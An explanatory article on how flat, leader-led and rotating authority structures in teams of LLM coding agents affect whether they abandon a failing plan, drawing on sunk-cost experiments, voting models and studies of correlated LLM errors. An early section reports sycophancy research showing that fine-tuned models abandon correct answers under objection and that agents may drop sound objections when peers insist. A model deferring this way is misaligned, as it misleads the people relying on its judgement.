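# How Authority Structure in LLM Agent Teams Affects Persistence in Failing Plans

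## Failing plans, sunk costs and kinds of authority

Software developers often give one programming job to a team of AI agents, which are programs that run on a large language model (LLM) and work towards a goal with little supervision. Whoever sets up the team must choose its authority structure, which is how it makes decisions. The agents can work as equals, answer to a leader, or take turns leading. This choice may affect how long the team continues with a failing plan.

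Suppose three coding agents are asked to speed up an online shop. In the first hour they agree on a design that keeps a second copy of the stock figures in fast memory. The tests fail because two customers can sometimes buy the same last item. The agents patch the code and that test passes, but another one fails, and the patch for the second fault brings back the first. After forty rounds, the agents have used most of their budget. The design might be one fix away from working, or it might never work. Should the team try another patch or throw the design out, and which agent gets to decide?

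### What an LLM agent works from

An LLM takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop, with instructions, memory and often tools. At each step, the surrounding software sends the model a body of text called the context. The model replies with an action, such as running the tests, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next step. By round forty, the context of an agent in the shop team holds the original instructions, messages from the other two agents, code, test output and the agent's own earlier reasoning, including whatever it wrote in favour of the design in the first hour. When the context grows too long, the software usually cuts or summarises the older parts. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the context to work from, so earlier rounds can affect its next step only through what the context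 still contains.

Much of that text comes from other agents, and LLMs tend to agree too readily, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when facts or sound judgement go against it.

The usual explanation is training on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to give every answer a score r, and the developers then push the LLM towards high-scoring answers without letting it drift too far from where it began. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the LLM ends up giving answer y with a probability proportional to

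π(y) · e^(βr(y)),

where π(y) is the probability before this training and β is the strength of the push. High scorers become more common at the expense of the rest. So if the raters favoured answers that go along with a user's false belief, and such answers are therefore over-represented among the high scorers, training makes them more frequent. Where the original model hardly ever wavered, there is little to amplify.

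That condition often fails. Human approval is one source of sycophancy, but probably not the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families after each stage of training. The preference stage raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the previous stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that raters lean slightly towards validating answers, but often most strongly where agreement is appropriate. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that a model can also acquire sycophancy from the other models that generated its preference data.

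For agent teams, what triggers sycophancy matters more than where it comes from. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated two behaviours across 13 versions of open models. Every base model (a model before any fine-tuning) deferred to claims in the prompt, and base models already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping an answer after the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every fine-tuned one. When the objection named an alternative, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as often as shaky ones.

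Those were multiple-choice questions, and the objections came from a simulated user. A message from a fellow agent also reaches the model as text in its context, so the same habits plausibly carry over, though that is an inference. An agent might withdraw a sound objection to the shop design once another agent insists, or abandon a sound design because another agent complained.

### When going on is right

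A failed test is not yet a reason to stop. Four quantities matter: the chance p that the plan will succeed if the team goes on, the value V of success, the cost c still to pay, and the value W of stopping now, meaning whatever the team could salvage or earn by doing something else. The team should go on only if

p·V − c > W.

Suppose a company has spent 8 million on a project and needs another 4 million (c) to finish it. Success would bring in 12 million (V), and stopping is worth nothing (W = 0). If the probability of success, p, is 0.25, continuing is worth 0.25 × 12 − 4 = −1 million, so the company should stop. If p is 0.5, continuing is worth 0.5 × 12 − 4 = +2 million, so the company should go on. The break-even point is p = (c + W)/V, which here is one in three.

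This comparison leaves out the 8 million already spent, but including it gives the same answer. At p = 0.5, a company that finishes will have spent 12 million in all and can expect 6 million back, a loss of 6 million. Nobody should have started the project at those odds, but stopping now loses 8 million, so finishing is still better by 2 million. At p = 0.25, the expected loss is 9 million for finishing and 8 million for stopping, so stopping is better. The 8 million cancels out because it is lost either way. Economists call an expense that no present choice can recover a sunk cost.

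Past work can still affect the decision through the other terms. It may have lowered c, since a design that is nine-tenths built takes less work to finish than a new one takes to build. It is also evidence about p. Forty failed patches should lower p, unless each removed a separate fault and the list of remaining faults is getting shorter. Similarly, after a long wait for a bus, the bus may be more likely to arrive in the next minute than it was in the first, and Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, accept that continuing to wait can therefore be rational.

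The rule as written also makes the choice all or nothing, whereas a coding team can usually run one more round and then reassess. In that case, c covers only that round, and part of the round's value is what the team learns about whether to continue. Developers can turn this into explicit thresholds for repairing or abandoning a plan if they can estimate p, which is the hard part when a program only half works.

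Persistence means continuing after bad results, whether or not continuing is justified. Escalation of commitment is the narrower case of putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already invested or decided, when the prospects do not justify it. Counting how often a team continues measures only persistence. To identify escalation, an experimenter also needs at least rough estimates of p, V, c and W, or a comparison in which only the past differs. Teams can also give up too soon. A team that quit at the first failed test would never escalate, but it would never finish anything difficult either. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* considers both mistakes, leaving a successful course too early and staying too long with a futile one.

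### How people treat what they have already spent

The classic experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), which tested 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. The students made financial decisions for an imaginary company. First, 10 million dollars went to one of its two divisions, consumer or industrial. The students then saw figures for the next five years and chose how to split another 20 million dollars between the divisions.

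Staw varied whether students made the first decision themselves or learned that another financial officer had made it. He also varied whether the figures showed that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept declining, or the reverse. He then measured how much of the 20 million students gave to the division that had received the first 10 million. They gave it the most when they had picked it themselves and it had then done badly.

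This two-by-two design is useful because nobody has to know p or V. The declining division may really have deserved more money, but its prospects are the same whoever chose it, so a funding gap between the students who chose it and the students who inherited the choice looks like an effect of responsibility. However, a student who picks the consumer division presumably thinks well of it, whereas a student who inherits that choice may not, and part of the gap could come from that earlier opinion rather than from saving face.

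The result has not held up well. Dhanda and colleagues repeated the procedure with 400 people online. On average, participants gave the division that received the first investment these amounts, in millions of dollars out of 20:

| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen division recovered | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Chosen division declined | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Participants in the replication gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, by $1.42 million after bad news and $2.47 million after good news. However, they gave the most after good news, whereas Staw's responsible students gave the most after bad news. Even the responsible participants put less than half of the money into a declining division. The replication describes these results as partial support.

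Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, did not replicate Staw's 1976 result. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants put more money into whichever product was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. The replication left out a step in which the students responsible for the first decision briefly justified it in writing. Nobody knows whether that explains the failure, but the omission may be relevant to LLM agents, which normally write out their reasons for a plan and reread them at every step. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, have since given Staw's task to an LLM, but the human baseline for that comparison is less reliable than the fame of the 1976 result suggests.

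Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of money already spent. Their best-known question puts the reader in charge of an airline company that has invested 10 million dollars in developing a plane invisible to radar. The project is 90 per cent complete when a competitor starts selling a plane that is also invisible to radar, and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 (85 per cent) said the company should spend the last tenth of the research money to finish its plane. Other students got a version in which the company had spent nothing on the plane and an employee proposed using the last million dollars of research money to build it, with the same competitor already selling. Only 10 of those 60 students (17 per cent) wanted to go ahead.

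The gap is large, but the two stories differ in more than the sunk cost. In the first, one more million buys a 10-million-dollar plane, and in the second it buys a 1-million-dollar plane, which might be a worse plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and reran the second story with 10 million in place of 1 million, and again 10 of 60 answered yes. That change makes the plane's value, V, the same in both stories but makes the remaining cost, c, ten times as high in the second, so neither comparison holds both V and c equal.

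A field experiment at the Ohio University theatre provides cleaner evidence, though of a much smaller effect. The ticket seller randomly charged season subscribers either the normal 15 dollars or 2 or 7 dollars less for the same tickets. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. With fewer than twenty people per group, these differences were barely significant on a one-sided test, and the differences over the last five plays were not significant.

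More recently, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work for a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better. Different estimates of p or V cannot explain keeping the old ticket, yet 23 per cent kept it. Ordinary attachment to things one owns accounted for roughly a third of that. Sunk costs therefore do influence people, but a good deal less than the radar question suggests. The effect may also depend on the method. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories and did the reverse in a behavioural task.

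Two smaller findings by Arkes and Blumer are relevant to teams. Students whose company had already spent money on the plane rated its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, while the others rated it at 34. The continuation rule excludes sunk costs, but they can still affect the result by inflating p, without the person doing the calculation realising it. When Arkes and Blumer changed the story so that readers were judging another company's project, the share in favour of finishing fell from 85 to 64 per cent, which was still a clear majority for a plane with little prospect of selling.

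### Who holds the decision

An authority link is a rule that lets one agent decide for another or make it redo work, unlike a channel that only lets agents talk. In the two-agent part of their study, Barkett and colleagues told one set of pairs that they were peers and would decide jointly. In the other set, a vice-president decided alone and an assistant could only advise. Pairs in both sets exchanged three rounds of messages, so the assistant could argue for as long as a peer could, but the vice-president could ignore its advice.

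A flat team has no authority links, and its members decide jointly or by vote. In a leader-led team, one agent makes the final decision or can direct the others. With rotating roles, the leader or decider changes during the task. If the shop team is flat, two votes out of three might be enough to drop the design. If it has a leader, the other two agents can object after every failed test, but the patching continues until the leader agrees to stop. If the decision passes to a different agent every ten rounds, the agent that decides on the forty-first patch may not be the one that chose the design. It is then in a similar position to the students who inherited another officer's investment, except that its context may still contain the first decider's arguments.

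Authority can also be divided, with different agents holding the rights to choose a plan, stop it and send work back. A reviewer that can return the code any number of times but cannot cancel the design might prolong a hopeless plan more than having no reviewer would. An agent that the prompts describe as a senior architect has none of these rights unless a rule grants them, but it may still get its way more often, judging by the professor in the experiments of Yao and colleagues.

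Authority is easy to confuse with the communication network, meaning which agents can read which messages, and with the division of labour, meaning which agent does what. In a flat shop team, all three agents write code, read everything and vote. If one of them is given the final decision and nothing else changes, any difference in how long the team persists comes from authority. If the other two also report only to the leader, the network has changed as well, and news of a failed test may reach the leader late or in a milder form. If the leader plans while the others code, the division of labour has changed too, and the leader no longer runs the tests itself.

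A leader-led team of that last kind might well stick with the broken design longer than the flat team it started from. The leader's authority could be the cause, but so could a softened report or the leader's distance from the failing code. Many comparisons between flat and leader-led teams of LLM agents change all three features together, so they can't identify the cause. Even the two-agent design has this problem to a small degree, because the prompts that took away the second agent's say in the decision also made it an assistant to a vice-president.

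## How the right to stop a plan changes the odds of stopping

Suppose the shop team's design is failing. Before any discussion, each of the three agents reads the test log and votes on whether to drop the design. Let q be the probability that an agent recognises the failure and votes to stop. Assume for now that the agents err independently, so one agent missing the failure doesn't make the others more likely to miss it. The team's chance of stopping then depends only on q, the number of agents and the rule for counting votes.

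### Four stopping rules

If one leader decides alone, the team stops with probability q. If all n agents must agree to stop, every one of them has to recognise the failure, which happens with probability qⁿ. If any one agent may stop the plan, the team carries on only when all of them miss the failure, so it stops with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Under majority rule, three agents can produce exactly two votes to stop in three ways, each with probability q²(1 − q), and three votes in one way, with probability q³. The total is

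3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and vote to stop a plan that would have worked. The same formulas cover this case, with the false-alarm rate in place of q. For three agents they give these chances of stopping:

| Who can stop the plan | Failing plan, q = 0.4 | Failing plan, q = 0.6 | Sound plan, false-alarm rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
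| A majority | 0.352 | 0.648 | 0.028 |
| Only all three together | 0.064 | 0.216 | 0.001 |
| Any one agent | 0.784 | 0.936 | 0.271 |

At q = 0.4, three agents drop the failing design 6 per cent of the time if all of them must agree to stop, and 78 per cent of the time if any one of them can stop it. Majority voting strengthens whichever way the agents already lean. With three agents, the majority's chance of stopping differs from a single agent's by q(1 − q)(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below one half and positive when it is above. With nine agents, the majority's chance would fall further to 0.267 at q = 0.4 and rise further to 0.733 at q = 0.6. So if agents usually miss the failure, perhaps because their contexts are full of arguments for the design, replacing the leader with a majority vote makes the team slightly more persistent.

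The differences add up when the team votes after every failed round. If each vote were independent of earlier votes, with q = 0.4, a leader would drop the design after 2.5 votes on average, a majority after 2.8, and a team that needs unanimity after nearly 16. Real agents reread their earlier reasoning, which would probably lengthen the delay, though more failed patches should shorten it by raising q.

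The majority result is a small case of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) explains that the theorem applies to a majority vote between two options by voters who meet simple conditions of competence and independence. If every voter is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If that probability is below one half, larger groups do worse.

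For stopping decisions, the competence condition has to hold separately for failing plans and sound plans. Suppose half of all plans are failing, and each agent votes to stop a failing plan with probability q = 0.4 and a sound plan with probability 0.1. Each agent is then right 65 per cent of the time, which is above the 50 per cent threshold in Condorcet's jury theorem. A majority of three is right 66 per cent of the time, but a majority of nine is right only 63 per cent of the time. A very large team would almost never stop a plan, so it would be right about half the time.

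### Which mistake costs more

At q = 0.6, a majority beats a single leader on both kinds of plan. Otherwise, a rule that stops more failing plans also stops more sound ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) analyses this trade-off for organisations that accept or reject projects. In its model, two evaluators each independently accept a given project with probability p. In a polyarchy, such as two competing firms, the project goes ahead if either evaluator accepts it, which has probability p(2 − p). In a hierarchy, a lower bureau and then a higher one must both accept it, which has probability p². A polyarchy therefore carries out more good projects and more bad ones. The model's hierarchy needs both acceptances, unlike a leader-led team, in which one agent's verdict is enough.

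New projects need approval to start, whereas a plan under way continues until someone stops it. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a decision rule has the opposite effect when members vote to reject a project instead of to accept it. If all three agents must agree to stop, any one of them can keep the plan going. Developers can give every agent the power to stop the plan by releasing the budget ten rounds at a time and requiring a unanimous vote to release each instalment.

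With two evaluators, the polyarchy and the hierarchy differ only when the evaluators disagree, so the better form depends on what a project with mixed reviews is worth. The same reasoning applies to a lone objector in the shop team. With q = 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the probability that exactly one agent votes to stop is 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.432 for a failing plan and 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243 for a sound one. If half of all plans are failing, a plan with one objector is failing 64 per cent of the time, so the team should stop if continuing a failing plan is as harmful as stopping a sound one. If only one plan in five is failing, that figure drops to 31 per cent and the team should carry on, but two votes to stop would raise it to 73 per cent.

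*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees of any size. Majority rule is optimal when members are as likely to miss a failure as to raise a false alarm and the average project has zero value. The agents in the example miss failures far more often (0.6) than they raise false alarms (0.1), which favours letting fewer than a majority stop the plan.

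All of this assumes q is fixed, but the rule might change q. In the 1985 model, firms in a polyarchy accept projects more cautiously than bureaus in a hierarchy, partly because nobody will recheck an acceptance. By the same logic, an agent that can stop the plan alone should require stronger evidence before it votes to stop. That would lower both q and the false-alarm rate, and narrow the gaps in the table. LLM agents could adjust this way only if their prompts included the rule.

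### When agents make the same mistake

Independence is the least realistic assumption so far. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and prove a revised jury theorem in which large crowds can err but still do better than small groups. Three agents that run on the same model and read the same log may have much more in common than three jurors.

A simple way to include shared error is to suppose that in a share r of cases all agents reach the same verdict, as if one of them had judged for the whole team, and that in the remaining cases they judge independently. The chance of stopping a failing plan is then

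r·q + (1 − r) × (the result for independent agents).

In this model r is also the ordinary correlation between any two agents' votes, so published correlations can stand in for it. For three agents at q = 0.4:

| Who can stop the plan | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A majority | 0.352 | 0.371 | 0.395 | 0.40 |
| Only all three together | 0.064 | 0.198 | 0.366 | 0.40 |
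| Any one agent | 0.784 | 0.630 | 0.438 | 0.40 |

At r = 1 the three agents always vote the same way, so all four rules stop the plan with probability q. Shared error therefore makes stopping more likely under the unanimity rule and less likely under the any-one rule. It also makes agreement among the agents less informative. If half of all plans are failing and a single agent votes to continue, the probability that the plan is failing is still 40 per cent. Three independent votes to continue would lower it to 23 per cent, but three votes at r = 0.9 lower it only to 39 per cent.

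*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the judgements of copies of one model can be correlated even when no chance event affects them all, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that, of every eight failing plans, a model has a 90 per cent chance of recognising each of three and a 10 per cent chance of recognising each of the other five. Its average q is 0.4, and the correlation between two copies is 0.625. A majority vote of three copies stops 38 per cent of failing plans. As more copies are added, the figure approaches 37.5 per cent, the share of failing plans that the model usually recognises, because extra copies can't help with a plan it usually misjudges.

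### How strongly LLM errors correlate

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and it stayed between 0.33 and 0.46 across other tasks and prompts. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about two independent voters, by the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 0.02 per cent for independent judges of the same accuracy.

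*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports similar averages for fifteen frontier models, 0.46 and 0.38 on two sets of questions. However, all fifteen failed together on about 3 per cent of questions, far more often than a common statistical model fitted to those averages predicts. In such cases, letting any agent stop the plan would not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, compared with 84.3 per cent for a majority vote and 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Letting any one agent stop a plan could use knowledge that is spread across the models, but it would also stop the plan at every false alarm.

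Evidence is uneven on whether mixing models from different companies lowers r. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same family were barely more correlated than other pairs, whereas *Hidden Clones* (2026) found correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them for models that answer questions about images. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, so consulting all three was hardly better than consulting one.

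Even a real drop in the correlation between two agents' errors may barely change how often both miss a failing plan. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge false claims, which resembles judging only failing plans. If two agents each miss an error with probability m, and their misses have correlation r, their formula for the chance that both miss it reduces to m² + r·m(1 − m), which is still m² when r is zero. When they read the models' verdicts from internal activations, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but both models accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent in cross-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

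*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) is the study that most closely matches the shop team. Li and Hai collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 LLMs on facts, mathematical solutions, truthfulness and code. The code task used 357 short programs, 157 of them with a planted bug that made the program fail a test. They report latent correlations, which assume a hidden continuous score behind each vote and are higher than r. The latent correlation between open models from different families averaged about 0.6, which corresponds to an r of about 0.41 if each agent votes to stop half the time. Repeated samples from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote of three such samples was hardly better than a single vote.

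Li and Hai also compared majority voting with setting the required number of votes according to how harmful each of the two mistakes is. The second approach cut losses by about 20 per cent in committees that included different models and by 2 per cent in committees made up of copies of the same model.

Changing the prompts may not make copies much more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning each copy a different reasoning strategy did not achieve this in competition mathematics. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation in Kohli's panel from 0.39 to 0.46, but lowered it among the open models that Li and Hai tested on fact-checking.

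A reasonable range for r is therefore 0.25 to 0.6 for different models, with 0.4 as a middle value, and 0.8 or more for copies that see the same material. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) fits that range. It found correlations of 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between copies when they estimated rough quantities. These figures all come from tasks with separate questions, and agents deciding whether to abandon their own half-finished work may behave differently. Still, the four rules differ little at r = 0.9, stopping the failing design between 37 and 44 per cent of the time. If three copies with the same context persist much longer under a leader than as equals, the cause is probably something other than how votes are counted, such as what the agents say to one another before they decide.

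## What experiments with human groups found

Any stopping rule depends on q, the chance that each member recognises a failing plan. People who chose a plan together may have talked one another into it, which would lower q. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied this by giving investment problems to individuals and to small groups. Few of these experiments varied who held authority, so most compare deciding together with deciding alone.

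### Do groups persist more than individuals?

Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, extended Staw's investment task to groups. They found no significant difference between the average amounts that individuals and groups committed, but this is weak evidence that the two behave alike. In their review *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) point out that such comparisons often have little statistical power at the group level. Sixty people make sixty decisions alone but only twenty in groups of three, so a real difference can go undetected. An average can also hide a mixture of groups that quit early and groups that invested heavily.

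According to Kerr and colleagues' summary, Whyte (1993), in *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, did find that groups were more influenced by sunk costs than individuals were. Whyte explained escalation by prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to gamble when every option looks like a loss. In the earlier example, a project has cost 8 million and needs another 4 million. Stopping means a certain loss of 8 million, while continuing has a 25 per cent chance of breaking even and a 75 per cent chance of losing 12 million. Continuing loses more on average, but a person who hates the certain loss may still gamble.

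On this account, escalation doesn't require self-justification, the wish to prove that one's earlier decision was right. A newcomer who counts the 8 million as a loss faces the same temptation to continue as the person who spent it. Morgan and Hansen (2006), in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, compared self-justification with prospect theory after removing differences in how the experimental conditions framed the choice, and found that prospect theory predicted escalation better. Responsibility may still contribute, since in *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing*, interacting groups escalated when they were responsible for an earlier, related investment.

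Seibert and Goltz (2001), in *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups*, gave individuals and three-person groups a modified version of Staw's task with a series of funding decisions instead of one. Groups put more money into the failing course of action than individuals did, but only after repeated decisions. Seibert and Goltz had predicted this from the choice shift, a group's tendency to settle on a more extreme position than its members held on average beforehand.

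Their result is the human one that most resembles a coding team's situation, since the team decides after every failed test whether to continue. It might also explain why Bazerman and colleagues found no difference. Staw's original procedure has only one decision after the bad news, and if each discussion pushes the members a little further towards the plan, a comparison that ends after one round will miss most of the effect.

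In an interview with the consultancy Aubrey Daniels, the researcher Donald Hantula said that groups of business students also persisted longer than individuals. Whether the students had worked together in class before made no difference. Groups escalated more when their members' individual decisions differed more from the group's decision. This suggests that a group can persist even when many of its members would have chosen otherwise, though interview remarks are weaker evidence than a full report.

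### How a majority can enlarge the mistake

Groups can exaggerate a bias without anyone becoming more committed. Kerr and colleagues analysed this with the social decision scheme model, which James Davis proposed in 1973. The model takes what members would choose alone and, for each possible split of opinion, assigns a probability to each group decision.

For a group of three, let s be the share of individuals who would continue with the plan. If chance alone determines who joins which group, the probability that the group continues is

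s³·d₃ + 3s²(1 − s)·d₂ + 3s(1 − s)²·d₁ + (1 − s)³·d₀,

where d₃ is the chance that a group continues when all three members initially favour continuing, d₂ is the chance when two do, and so on. In a group where the majority always wins, d₃ and d₂ are 1 while d₁ and d₀ are 0.

Arkes and Blumer's radar-plane question gives some numbers to try. The first row of this table shows the percentages of students who went ahead on their own, and the other rows show the percentages of three-person groups that would do so under different schemes, with gaps calculated before rounding:

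| How members' views combine | Money already spent | Nothing spent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person decides alone | 85 | 17 | 69 |
| The majority wins | 94 | 7 | 87 |
| With any disagreement, either side is equally likely to win | 81 | 21 | 60 |
| One advocate of stopping is enough | 62 | under 1 | 62 |
| One advocate of continuing is enough | over 99 | 42 | 58 |

Majority rule widens the gap between conditions from 69 to 87 points, although members of these imaginary groups change their minds only when outvoted. In the last row, where a single advocate can keep a plan alive, groups continue more often in both conditions, but the measured effect of sunk costs shrinks. An experimenter who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that these groups handle sunk costs better than individuals do.

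Majority rule can also correct the mistake when most individuals avoid it. In the lottery-ticket experiment by Ronayne and colleagues, 23 per cent of people kept the worse ticket. If groups of three from the same population decided by majority, only 13 per cent of the groups would keep it. Kerr and colleagues concluded that whether groups or individuals are more biased depends on the size of the group, members' initial judgements, the size and type of the bias and, above all, how the group reaches its judgement.

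A group's official voting rule is only part of that process. The numbers d₃ to d₀ summarise everything that happens between the members' private opinions and the final decision, including persuasion and conformity. According to Kerr and colleagues, "majority wins" has the widest empirical support as a description of what groups do, especially on questions with no demonstrably correct answer. On arithmetic problems and similar tasks, one member who knows the answer can often convince the rest. This requires the others to share the standards by which the answer counts as correct, but shared standards can be unsound, as they were among Galileo's inquisitors.

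Smith, Tindale and Steiner (1998), in *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations*, tested which of these patterns applies to sunk costs by comparing individuals with groups. They also varied whether the decision-makers had to justify their choice to a superior. Both individuals and groups showed the sunk-cost effect. Within the groups, majorities that made the mistake had more influence than minorities that reasoned correctly, so pointing out that past spending is irrelevant didn't persuade others the way showing the solution to an arithmetic problem can.

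Smith and colleagues explained the group decisions by two competing ways of understanding the task, one that favours honouring the sunk cost and one that favours economic rationality. Most people know both the rule against waste and the rule against throwing good money after bad. A lone critic can appeal to the second rule, but the majority can reply with the first. In the shop team, a failed test can show that the current patch is wrong, but it rarely shows that the whole design can't work, so the majority can still argue for continuing with it.

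### When everyone had to agree at the start

*Psychological Entrapment in Group Decision-Making* (Kameda and Sugimori, 1993) is the closest human test of how decision rules affect escalation. In two experiments, Kameda and Sugimori assigned three-person groups to make an initial decision by either majority or unanimity rule. They then looked at whether the groups became entrapped, meaning that they stayed with their chosen course of action when they should have left it. As predicted, groups that had to make the initial decision unanimously became entrapped more often.

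Kameda and Sugimori varied the rule that groups used to make their initial decision, so their result suggests that the way a team adopts a plan affects how long it keeps it. However, groups that had just practised unanimity might have kept seeking everyone's consent when the plan failed. This could explain some of the difference, because requiring everyone's consent to stop a plan lets any one member block stopping.

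Kameda and Sugimori's results pointed to two causes, the similarity of members' opinions before they began to interact and a norm of rationalisation in the group. They connected this norm with groupthink, Irving Janis's term for when a close group's wish for agreement weakens its critical judgement. Members who share an opinion from the start have nobody to remind them later of the case against the plan. A group that has worked to persuade every member has also produced reasons for the plan, which it can reuse when bad news arrives. Other research has found that unanimity rules lead to more discussion, and that members identify more with decisions that everyone accepted.

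Homogeneity could matter a great deal for LLM agents, because copies of one model usually reach the same conclusion from the same material. They may therefore start out as homogeneous as the most uniform human groups under either rule. If so, changing the team's rule from unanimity to majority would remove only part of the problem.

No member could decide for the others in either of Kameda and Sugimori's arrangements, so both correspond to flat teams, and the experiments don't show whether a leader would have helped. Three large experiments on foreign-policy decisions compared hierarchical with horizontal groups, and neither structure significantly reduced members' biases towards conflict. Those biases differ from escalation, but the result gives no reason to assume that hierarchy corrects a group's errors.

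### Noticing failure and defending the plan

Working in a group can make people either more or less likely to persist in a failing plan. With more members, somebody is more likely to notice the failure, because one may catch an error that another missed, or two may hold pieces of evidence that reveal the problem only when combined. Kerr and colleagues list one experiment in which discussion removed people's tendency to keep believing a theory after the evidence no longer supported it, although individuals in that study showed no clear bias on the main measures.

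Agreement tends to make groups persist in a failing plan. Members who adopted the plan together may interpret bad news more generously and hesitate to reconsider their decision. They may also pay less attention because someone else could spot the problem, and information known to only one member often never comes up in discussion.

Having more people who might notice a failing plan can offset a large loss of objectivity, but only if one objection is enough to stop the plan. Suppose that a person deciding alone stops a failing plan with probability 0.4, and that joint commitment lowers each group member's chance of voting to stop to 0.16. If any one of three members can stop the plan, the group stops it 41 per cent of the time, about as often as the lone decider. If stopping takes a majority, the figure falls to 7 per cent.

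A mathematical model by Ignacio Duran, Alejandro Montecinos-Pearce and Pablo Rodrigo describes a still worse case, in which some committee members secretly work against the common interest. Esade's *What game theory can tell us about group decision-making* explains that the model treats the committee as a group of generals who receive private signals, exchange messages and decide by majority. Loyal members are in the majority, but if that majority is so narrow that every loyal vote matters, escalation never stops once it starts. For example, if two members of a five-member committee always vote to continue, the committee can stop only if the other three all vote to stop, so majority rule works like unanimity among those three. This result is theoretical, and ordinary experimental groups are probably less extreme.

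### How settled the evidence is

Escalation itself is much better supported than any claim about groups. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of over 160 studies, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money and time. They also concluded that researchers had concentrated on features of the project and the individual's psychology and had neglected social and structural factors. Authority structure is one of those neglected factors, so the many escalation studies provide little evidence about whether a flat group persists longer than one with a leader.

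There was even less evidence comparing groups with individuals when Kerr and colleagues reviewed it. They found fewer than 30 studies across 15 kinds of bias, and the studies had too little in common for a meta-analysis. For sunk costs, their table listed only Whyte's experiment. Across all the biases, the most common result was that groups amplified the bias, but this result did not predominate. The later experiments by Smith and colleagues and by Seibert and Goltz fit the cautious conclusion that groups are not reliably better than individuals at dropping a failing plan, and may be worse when the decision comes up repeatedly.

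Sleesman and colleagues' later review, *Putting Escalation of Commitment in Context* (2017), covers several levels of organisation. *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* (2018), a University of Delaware article about that work, advises people to weigh continuing against a specific alternative instead of against quitting. In the continuation rule, this means estimating W, the value of doing something else, which a team absorbed in its plan can easily treat as zero. A group can follow this advice under any authority structure.

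### Motives that an LLM may lack

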